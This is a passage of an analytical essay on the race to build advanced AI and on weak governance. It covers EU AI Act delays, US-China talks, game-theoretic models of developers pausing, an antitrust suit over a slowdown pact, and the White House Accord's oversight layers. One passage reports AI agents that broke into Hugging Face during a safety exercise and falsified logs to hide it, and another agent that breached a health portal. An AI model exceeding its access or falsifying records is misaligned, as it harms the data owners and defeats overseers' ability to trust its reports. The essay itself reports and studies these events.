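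The risk that companies will move away weakens a rule only if moving would let them escape it. The European Union's AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, so an American company that sells there can't avoid the Act by staying in California. The EU may still worry that the Act holds back European companies or provokes the American government.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems built into products such as medical devices, it is now August 2028.

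The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives several reasons for delaying the rules. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, as was official guidance, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Keeping the original date would also have made compliance much more expensive. The regulation does not list foreign rivals as a reason.

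However, concern about rivals was part of the campaign that led to the regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, connects the regulation to a report by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, who warned that heavy regulation could make EU companies less competitive "compared to other blocs". EU leaders took up Draghi's report in October 2024, before Trump returned to office and before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can have started the campaign.

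Lobbying also played a part. When the European Commission asked for evidence, several business representatives wanted the high-risk rules delayed, while campaign groups and citizens saw no need for a delay. Smaller companies mostly asked for guidance and simpler procedures instead of changes to the law. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028, and the EU adopted them. But the Commission had already proposed those dates as the latest possible ones, so the lobby did not choose them. CCIA Europe also wanted existing generative AI systems to have a full year before they had to mark their output as AI-generated. The EU gave them four months, two fewer than the Commission had proposed.

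The official and political reasons for the delay can both be true. Companies would have struggled to comply in August 2026 because the standards were late, but the EU could have responded with, for example, a period of lenient enforcement. It may have chosen a delay instead because it wanted to help European companies. The Commission made this harder to judge by skipping a separate impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. American developers spend far more than that, so the delay can hardly have been enough to help Europe catch up.

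An earlier change to the Act fits the theory better. According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. Those requirements apply directly to frontier developers, whereas the duties the EU postponed in 2026 mostly concern how businesses use AI. Chatham House also cites the British government, which promised to regulate AI and then focused on attracting American investment.

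### A proposal that looks like a trap

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised their officials to hold talks on the dangers of AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, citing four attendees, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. The Chinese officials treated the risk of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American export controls, which they saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally views any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

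China's foreign ministry published its own short account of the meeting. The ministry described the discussion as in-depth, professional and constructive, listed AI's risks among the subjects, and said that the Chinese side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. This confirms that export controls came up, but not that the Chinese officials dismissed everything else.

If Sullivan is right, the race weakened the talks because the United States, trying to stay ahead, had begun restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Two years later, a proposal to limit the most capable AI would have sounded to Beijing like a second restriction, even if the Americans were sincere. A limit at that point could also have preserved the American lead.

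Two other explanations don't involve a trap. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so losing control of it seemed a remote problem. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. China may instead have complained about export controls as a way to bargain. The Los Angeles Times notes that it has often presented itself as the weaker party in negotiations to win concessions, for instance when it joined the World Trade Organization.

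The United States and China each fear that an agreement could be a trap. Many in Washington believe that past agreements with China put American companies at a disadvantage. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says that each country sees the other as the problem.

An agreement later in 2024 suggests what kinds of limits can survive this suspicion. In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement did not cover chips or the speed of AI research, so neither side could use it to slow the other down. It also required little sacrifice, because a government that wants to keep control of its nuclear weapons already has good reason not to hand them to an AI.

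Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but says the team was not particularly interested. That changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and officials began exploring an emergency channel.

### Laws that take longer than models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. If the new deadline holds, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 40 months after the Act came into force. If the lead on Epoch AI's index keeps changing as often as it did up to June 2026, about 25 models will hold it during those 40 months.

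Legislators can move faster when they want to. The law that postponed the high-risk duties took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. It also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council, which represents the member states, added this ban to the Commission's original proposal in March 2026, and it was law by July.

Enforcement has been slower than legislation. Until someone defines "safe enough" in detail, companies can't show that their products meet the standard and inspectors can't enforce it. Regulators also have much less money than the companies they oversee. Chatham House notes that Britain's AI Safety Institute started with £100 million for two years, which is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

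In the United States the delay comes earlier, because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. According to The Straits Times, Congress lacks technical expertise and struggles with basic questions such as who should regulate AI. The House of Representatives went into recess on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, and was not due back until after the elections on 3 November.

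The race is only partly to blame for this. A single company with no rivals could also develop AI faster than legislators could follow, and a standards committee can miss its deadlines even when the technology changes slowly. The race is responsible only for the additional speed, but that could be substantial. In Gan's illustrative model, a common rule makes the most dangerous period almost four times as long, and a delay of that size would give the EU time to finish its standards.

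### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talking about a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Officials who believe they are in a race may accept less safety work and become less willing to cooperate, and foreign governments that hear them may start racing in response. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of an all-out Chinese race to superintelligence and that the American belief in one could help bring it about.

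Arbel and Tokson explain how the belief that a rival is racing could become self-fulfilling. One country invests more in AI because it thinks its rival is racing. The rival can't be sure that the investment is defensive, so it invests more too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right. Each round of spending makes the belief more accurate.

The belief that a rival is racing is hard to correct with evidence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that people in American AI circles find it hard to believe that China isn't focused on AGI. When China says its priority is practical applications, some wonder whether this is cover for a secret programme in the mountains. If they treat even a denial as a sign of racing, China can say little to change their minds.

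The standard reply is that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. Remler argues that China did not choose to be behind. The heads of its leading AI companies have complained that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier, and some have said they may never catch up. The companies are also short of money. Sheehan pointed out in 2026 that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. On this account, Chinese companies concentrate on applications because they lack the means to race for AGI.

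Both explanations fit what Chinese companies do now, but they lead to different predictions about how those companies would use more chips. Remler is probably right if the companies use most of them to train frontier models, while Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better case if they put them into factories and robots. Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China could provide a first test.

American companies would still compete with one another if nobody mentioned China, so dropping talk of a race with China would probably not slow them down much. It might affect regulation more. Arbel and Tokson argue that the idea of a race keeps governments from weighing AI's costs and benefits as they ordinarily do for drugs, cars and power plants. For example, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely, he declared that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment",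 meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users. He may be right about some military systems and wrong about others, but officials who believe they are in a race have a reason not to compare the two risks.

### Weak rules without a race

The United States had few binding rules on AI even before Trump declared a race. Chatham House points out that Biden's 2023 executive order concentrated on innovation and placed very few binding limits on developers. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so DeepSeek's release of R1 the same day can't have been the reason. A long-standing Republican dislike of federal regulation contributed, and a general fear of China may have as well.

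Even if China were not part of the debate, domestic politics would also make a new law difficult to pass. Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagree about how to regulate AI, and overriding a veto by Trump would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

Compliance costs can also weaken rules even without a race. More than half of the savings the European Commission expected from its changes to the AI Act came from relaxing companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Small firms found this duty burdensome whether or not they had foreign competitors.

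Concerns about sovereignty are harder to separate from the race. Chatham House reports that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training methods. Most states dislike foreign inspectors, but they have much more reason to keep them out when a competitor could use what the inspectors learn. The United States, by contrast, is reluctant because it can regulate its own companies and sees little benefit in letting other countries help decide how.

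Racing does not always defeat regulation. When the EU delayed its duties on high-risk AI systems, the duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models, stayed in force, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The regulation that delayed the high-risk duties also strengthened the EU's AI Office, which now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and can inspect premises and impose fines.

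The EU has few frontier developers, though, so it gives up little by regulating them. Its strictness fits the idea that racing weakens rules mainly in the countries that are racing. That strictness could also have nothing to do with AI, since the EU adopted strict rules on personal data long before the present race.

California is a better test because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there, so it has more to lose than any other state if AI companies leave. The federal plan of July 2025 also threatened the funding of states with burdensome AI laws. Two months later, California became the first state to pass a safety law for frontier developers. New York followed with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one.

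California's law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not limit how fast they can develop new models, and the penalty is small if a month's head start is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, which OpenAI had warned could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

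## How weak rules speed up racing

A developer that wants to slow down under a law like California's has to do it alone, without knowing whether its rivals will follow. Premise 5, that weak rules intensify racing, rests on the claim that a developer loses a lot by slowing down alone and achieves little.

### One developer slows down

Gan uses his model of three racing developers to compare restraint by one developer with a rule that applies to all three. He fixes one developer's capability research at a low share of its computing power and lets the other two choose the share that suits them best.

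| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if a common rule sets that share for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the developer gives up almost all of its capability research but achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the developer's own slowdown. Under Gan's formulas, the risk would be 61 percent if the rivals had not reacted, so their reaction lowers it by only about four percentage points.

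The rivals slow down a little because they have more to lose. In Gan's calibration, a developer's ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize is worth 3. With three evenly matched competitors, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so each has 2 at stake, 1 from its business and 1 from its chance at the prize. A month's head start adds about 1.7 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its stake.

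When one developer drops out, the other two each have about an even chance of winning, and their stakes each rise to 2.5. A month's head start is now worth slightly more, about 0.056, because it shifts the odds more in a race between two. But that is only 2.25 percent of a developer's stake, and a catastrophe would destroy the whole stake. A rival that used to accept a month's delay only if it removed 8.3 percent of the hazard now accepts one that removes 7.5 percent. That is still far above the 0.25 percent that would be enough under a common rule.

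The rivals might even speed up if the prize is smaller. Under the same formulas, this happens when the prize is worth less than one developer's ordinary business, because the closer contest then matters more than the larger stake.

A developer that holds back alone is also worse off. In the last row, it finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 1 percent. Allowing for delay and the risk of catastrophe, each developer's expected payoff is about 0.5 when all three race. If one holds back alone, it gets about 0.4 and each rival gets about 1.0. Under a common rule, each gets about 1.6. A developer could therefore sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to hold back first.

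In Gan's model, developers choose one speed at the start and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise to go slowly. Real companies can punish such a rival, but only if they notice that it has broken its promise.

### Stopping when rivals can't see it

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

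*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines why two companies might not stop even though both would like to. In this model, unlike their other one, each company advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Its profits grow with its own technology and shrink with its rival's. The danger depends on whichever company is further ahead and ends when both have stopped.

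If each company immediately sees the other stop, the race ends at the level of technology where the danger is large enough that a company would stop even if its rival stood still. If one company stops there, the other sees this and has no reason to continue, so it stops too. The first company can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger and won't give its rival the market.

This reasoning fails when news is delayed. Until its rival notices, a company that stops racing loses ground and still faces the danger. The table uses an example from Fudenberg and Koh in which news takes an average of two periods to arrive, while constant racing leads to disaster after an average of one period. Payoffs are multiples of a company's current profit per period.

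| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops now | 10 | 0.7 |
| Company races until it learns that its rival has stopped | 5.5 | 1.2 |

A company that is sure its rival will also stop racing should stop now. A company with doubts may prefer to wait for proof that its rival will stop, but the rival may be waiting for the same proof. The result is a war of attrition, in which each company keeps racing in the hope that the other will give in first.

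The outcome depends on how fast news travels. If it travels quickly, the company that holds out gains very little, so one company soon gives in and the two don't go far past the safe level. If it travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium, though the companies may still stop. In the example, when each company knows the other is willing to stop, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 periods.

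Distrust does more damage than slow news. Fudenberg and Koh add some chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. A company that simply doesn't believe in the danger would behave in the same way, so this is a realistic worry. With an average delay of two periods, their formulas give three cases:

- If each company thinks its rival is less than 9 percent likely to be willing to stop, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
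- Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop at once or both race forever.
- Above 17 percent, two willing companies will probably stop. At 50 percent, the chance that they race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

Such a low level of trust is enough only because the example assumes extreme danger. If the danger per period were 40 percent lower, racing until disaster would be the only equilibrium whenever trust was below 38 percent.

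Better monitoring can keep companies racing when they might otherwise have stopped. Suppose each company thinks its rival is 10 percent likely to be willing to stop. If monitoring takes an average of two periods to provide proof, both may stop at once. If the delay falls to 1.25 periods, the wait is short enough that each company prefers to hold out for proof, and neither ever stops. The delay has to fall below about 0.8 periods before stopping becomes possible again.

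The model assumes that a company that stops can't restart, whereas real pauses are temporary. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if companies could restart, the threat of renewed racing could either lead them to stop earlier or prolong the race.

### Four steps in the summer of 2026

Between July and September 2026, people at American AI companies described this problem publicly and then tried to solve it. The table lists each step, including a lawsuit against the attempt, and shows how much force each one had.

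| Step | Whom it binds | What outsiders can check | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | No company | No company promise to check | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay and the replies, from 12 September | Companies that made promises, by their own word | Whether they admit outside evaluators | Embarrassment |
| *Buist v. Anthropic*, 18 September | Nobody yet, but four companies if the plaintiffs win | Internal records, if the case gets that far | Triple damages for an illegal agreement, and court penalties for defying an injunction |
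| White House Accord, 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety controls, through an auditor who need not publish the results | No set penalty |

The July letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the phrase and names the leading companies as the signatories, though the letter appears to have come from employees. The letter is direct testimony for premise 5 from people in a position to know, but it doesn't show how much faster any company went because of the pressure.

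Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and asked the industry to coordinate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). The firmest promises were about access for outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to letting them work inside the company and that Altman promised to match this. Evaluators could make a later pause easier to confirm, but neither promise limits how fast a company develops AI.

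Amodei saw that talks between competitors could break competition law. He wanted the US government to mediate or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

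### May competitors agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. It applies only to agreements, so a company that pauses on its own does not violate it. But pausing alone is the kind of restraint that puts the company at the greatest disadvantage and achieves the least, while a private agreement that also bound its rivals could expose all of them to legal action.

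Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (xAI's newer name) and Google in federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. They want triple damages and an injunction, and they hope to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

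According to Stan, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

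Good intentions may be a weak defence. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Court ruled that competitors could not defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

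The plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed. A company can praise a rival's essay without promising to delay a model, and each company could say that it made its own decisions. It would also be hard to estimate how much better a subscriber's chatbot would have been without the alleged agreement.

The antitrust risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which courts judge some joint research and standard-setting by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Shared methods for testing models probably qualify for this treatment more easily than a limit on research, which directly restricts how good the products become. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, describe Amodei's essay as a call for the industry "to deliberately slow capability development". An agreement to do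 that would look more like a limit on research than a testing standard.

According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety but call Amodei's proposal a "shortcut". They don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption from competition law. Developers that want a common rule can therefore either arrange one themselves and risk triple damages, or ask for one from a president who calls the danger a hoax.

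Critics suspect that safety is a pretext. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests how to organise safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed the proposed pact as a club that had set its membership rules before announcing who was invited. Amodei's essay gave the newspaper some grounds for suspicion, since he said openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

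The companies' support for a common rule doesn't show whether they are sincere. In Gan's model, such a rule triples their expected payoffs, so even a developer that cared only about its own money would want one. The whole gain comes from avoiding a catastrophe, which isn't a sinister motive. But the model doesn't include prices, so it leaves out the plaintiffs' worry that companies could charge the same for a worse product once they no longer have to outdo each other. An exemption limited to safety, with a government official at the meetings and published minutes, would partly address that worry.

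When Stan wrote about the case two days after the filing, it was still at the complaint stage and the plaintiffs' class was only proposed. The companies had not responded to requests for comment the day before. Even without a ruling, the threat of triple damages gives company lawyers a reason to advise against any discussion of speed.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

Eleven days after the plaintiffs filed their suit, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

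- internal controls that monitor its models' alignment and their capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to a law firm that Gan cites, this may itself raise antitrust concerns. The text suggests that turning the four layers into law over time may make sense. It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

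Gan argues that the Accord will therefore not slow the race. A month's head start is as useful to a developer with an auditor as to one without, and its rivals can still speed up. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its own speed.

The audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. Gan estimates that if every developer raised the share of computing power it spends on safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so developers would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would bring the risk down to 4 percent.

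That estimate probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up. If they spend 75 percent of their computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety, they have none left to serve customers. Gan's model allows this because it leaves out revenue from customers. Real companies need that revenue, so they would be less able to cancel out the benefit of the audits.

Gan's own figures provide a good case for the Accord. If everyone increased safety effort fivefold, the risk would fall by 21 percentage points, slightly more than the 18 points that one developer achieves by almost giving up capability research, and nobody would have to sacrifice the lead. The Accord is unlikely to raise safety effort that much unless its effect is very large, but even a smaller increase would be worthwhile, and it is easier to obtain than a speed limit, which Trump opposes. Leaving out a speed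 limit also keeps the signatories further from the conduct that the *Buist* plaintiffs call illegal.

The Accord's auditors might be more useful for confirming that a company has stopped than for the audits themselves. Companies in *Racing to Ruin* fail to stop because they can't quickly confirm that a rival has stopped, and an auditor already inside the rival could confirm it within days. The Accord doesn't give auditors that job or require anyone to publish their findings. Both could be changed without a new institution, but the changes would help only among the signatories, which include no Chinese developer.

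## Whether the two effects add up to a loop

Racing can weaken rules, and weak rules can speed up racing, without the two forming a self-reinforcing loop, because in a loop each must respond to changes in the other. Suppose that rivalry with China has already led Washington to reject every international limit on AI. If the rivalry then becomes fiercer, Washington has no limits left to reject. Similarly, if developers are already going as fast as their supply of chips allows, dropping another rule would not make them any faster.

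### How a disturbance grows

Two equations show how strong the responses have to be. They are only an illustration, not a published model, and they use invented numbers. Let *R* be the intensity of racing and *G* the strength of governance, each on an arbitrary scale:

*R* = *R*₀ − *aG*

*G* = *G*₀ − *bR*

*R*₀ is how hard competitors would race if there were no rules, and *G*₀ is how strong the rules would be if there were no race. One extra point of governance slows the race by *a*, and one extra point of racing weakens governance by *b*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

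*R* = (*R*₀ − *aG*₀) / (1 − *ab*)

so anything that adds 1 to *R*₀ raises *R* by 1/(1 − *ab*).

Suppose *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, and a surprisingly good Chinese AI model adds 1 to the intensity of racing. Governance weakens by 0.5, which adds another 0.4 to racing. That weakens governance by a further 0.2, which adds 0.16 to racing, and so on. The total increase in racing is 1.67, of which the loop contributes 0.67. If either *a* or *b* were zero, the total would stay at 1. If *ab* were 0.9, the total would be 10. When *ab* reaches 1, each round is as large as the last, and the race escalates until something outside the equations stops it, such as a shortage of chips.

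The same loop also magnifies improvements, and a stronger loop magnifies them more. With these numbers, a treaty that adds 1 to *G*₀ slows the race by 1.33, compared with 0.8 if racing had no effect on rules.

### Alarm as a brake

Racing also causes accidents, which can raise support for rules. This is a balancing feedback. If each point of racing strengthens governance by *c* in this way, *b* becomes *b* − *c*.

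| *c* | Net weakening of rules per point of racing | Final increase in racing after a disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.86 |

In the last row, alarm outweighs competitive pressure. More racing leads to stronger rules, and the loop damps itself.

These are final values, and the two effects may not occur at the same time. A government can drop a testing bill within weeks of a rival's advance, whereas an accident may take a year to happen and a law another year to pass. Even with *c* at 0.7, the increase in racing could climb towards 1.67 before settling at 0.86, and the lower final value would not help if a catastrophe happened before then.

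Accidents can also slow developers directly, without any new rule, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 suggest. If each point of racing makes developers hold back by *d* because of accidents, the multiplier is 1/(1 + *d* − *a*(*b* − *c*)). With *c* at 0, raising *d* from 0 to 0.2 lowers the multiplier from 1.67 to 1.25. A slower race after an accident therefore does not prove that governance has improved.

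### Richardson's arms races

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, described arms races with similar equations in *Generalized Foreign Politics* (1939). If *x* and *y* are the armaments of two rivals, then

yearly change in *x* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

yearly change in *y* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, while *α* and *β* measure how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances and ambitions that would lead a side to arm even against an unarmed rival. If *αβ* is greater than *kl*, armaments settle at a stable level. If it is smaller, they can grow without limit. In the stable case, the two sides' reactions to each other multiply the effect of an increase in one side's grievances by 1/(1 − *kl*/*αβ*), so *kl*/*αβ* plays the same role as *ab* above.

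But the rivals in Richardson's model react directly to each other, and the model doesn't include rules. AI developers can react in the same way. When one company brings a release forward, another may hurry even if neither has considered regulation. An accelerating race is therefore weak evidence for a loop between racing and rules. Better evidence would be a case where the race weakened a rule and the weaker rule then led developers to speed up.

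Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of two European alliances before 1914 and found a close fit. But from the growth of their combined spending, he could work out only the difference between reaction and restraint, not the size of each. Researchers studying AI would have a similar problem. If they found that governance weakened by 0.2 for each point of racing, they would know *b* − *c* but not whether alarm was absent or outweighed.

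### Why nobody knows the numbers

Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *c* for AI, or even agreed on a scale for racing and governance. The cases in the last two sections are evidence that the effects exist, but they give almost no idea of their size. Fast racing and weak rules occur together, but this is little help in estimating their size, because either could cause the other, or distrust between Washington and Beijing could cause both.

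To estimate *b*, researchers would need an event that changed the race for reasons unrelated to the rules. To estimate *a*, they would need a change in the rules that had nothing to do with the race. DeepSeek's release of R1 was such an event, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI was such a rule change, but both happened on 20 January 2025, so their effects are hard to separate.

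### Two alarms in 2026

Without measurements to go on, the events of 2026 are the best available test of whether alarm can outweigh competition. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview caused the first scare, in the spring. According to the Los Angeles Times, people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into the computer systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Before Trump's visit to China in May, American officials were discussing an emergency channel with Beijing.

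Mythos may also have made the race more intense. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the newspaper that many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair". Some may have given up on catching the Americans, but others may have tried harder. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks with China on governing AI, because policymakers thought the winner of the race would take everything.

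The second scare came in July, when nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. OpenAI said publicly that it had no evidence that individual patients' records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

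Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating several AI companies. But its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

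### A dialogue and an incident channel

The United States and China began their AI dialogue while both were rejecting calls to slow down. In mid-September 2026, China's foreign ministry joined Trump in dismissing the American executives' appeal and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent was still willing to discuss shared risks, and later that month he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue as part of a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed this.

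At their Washington summit a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House announcement did not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was also unclear what the two governments would have to tell each other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

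The two governments still have to settle most of the practical details. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would probably meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

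Even a well-designed channel would not slow the race by itself, because it would not reduce the gain from finishing first. Its main purpose is to stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. That could prevent a war, which is reason enough to build it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government could assure the other today that an accident was not an attack.

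It could affect the race indirectly, though. In a trust dilemma, each government needs to know that the other also fears a catastrophe. A government that regularly reported its own accidents would give some evidence of that fear, and if both governments had seen such reports, they might find it easier to agree on limits.

### What November produced

The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have confirmed by early December that the meeting took place, and no results are known. Bessent had said earlier in November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

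Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times. Such an agreement would cover far more than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons.

The pledge is hard to assess because it does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Xinhua, the Chinese government news agency, gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí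 rozhodovat algoritmus*. This Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. By late November neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The pledge therefore covers both of the leading countries, but nobody outside their armed forces can check it and there is no known penalty for breaking it. Bessent also said the pledge had "nothing to do with competition". An army can keep a human in charge of every major operation and still want the most capable AI as soon as possible.

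Meanwhile, the United States was trying to slow China down. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry called the measures an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

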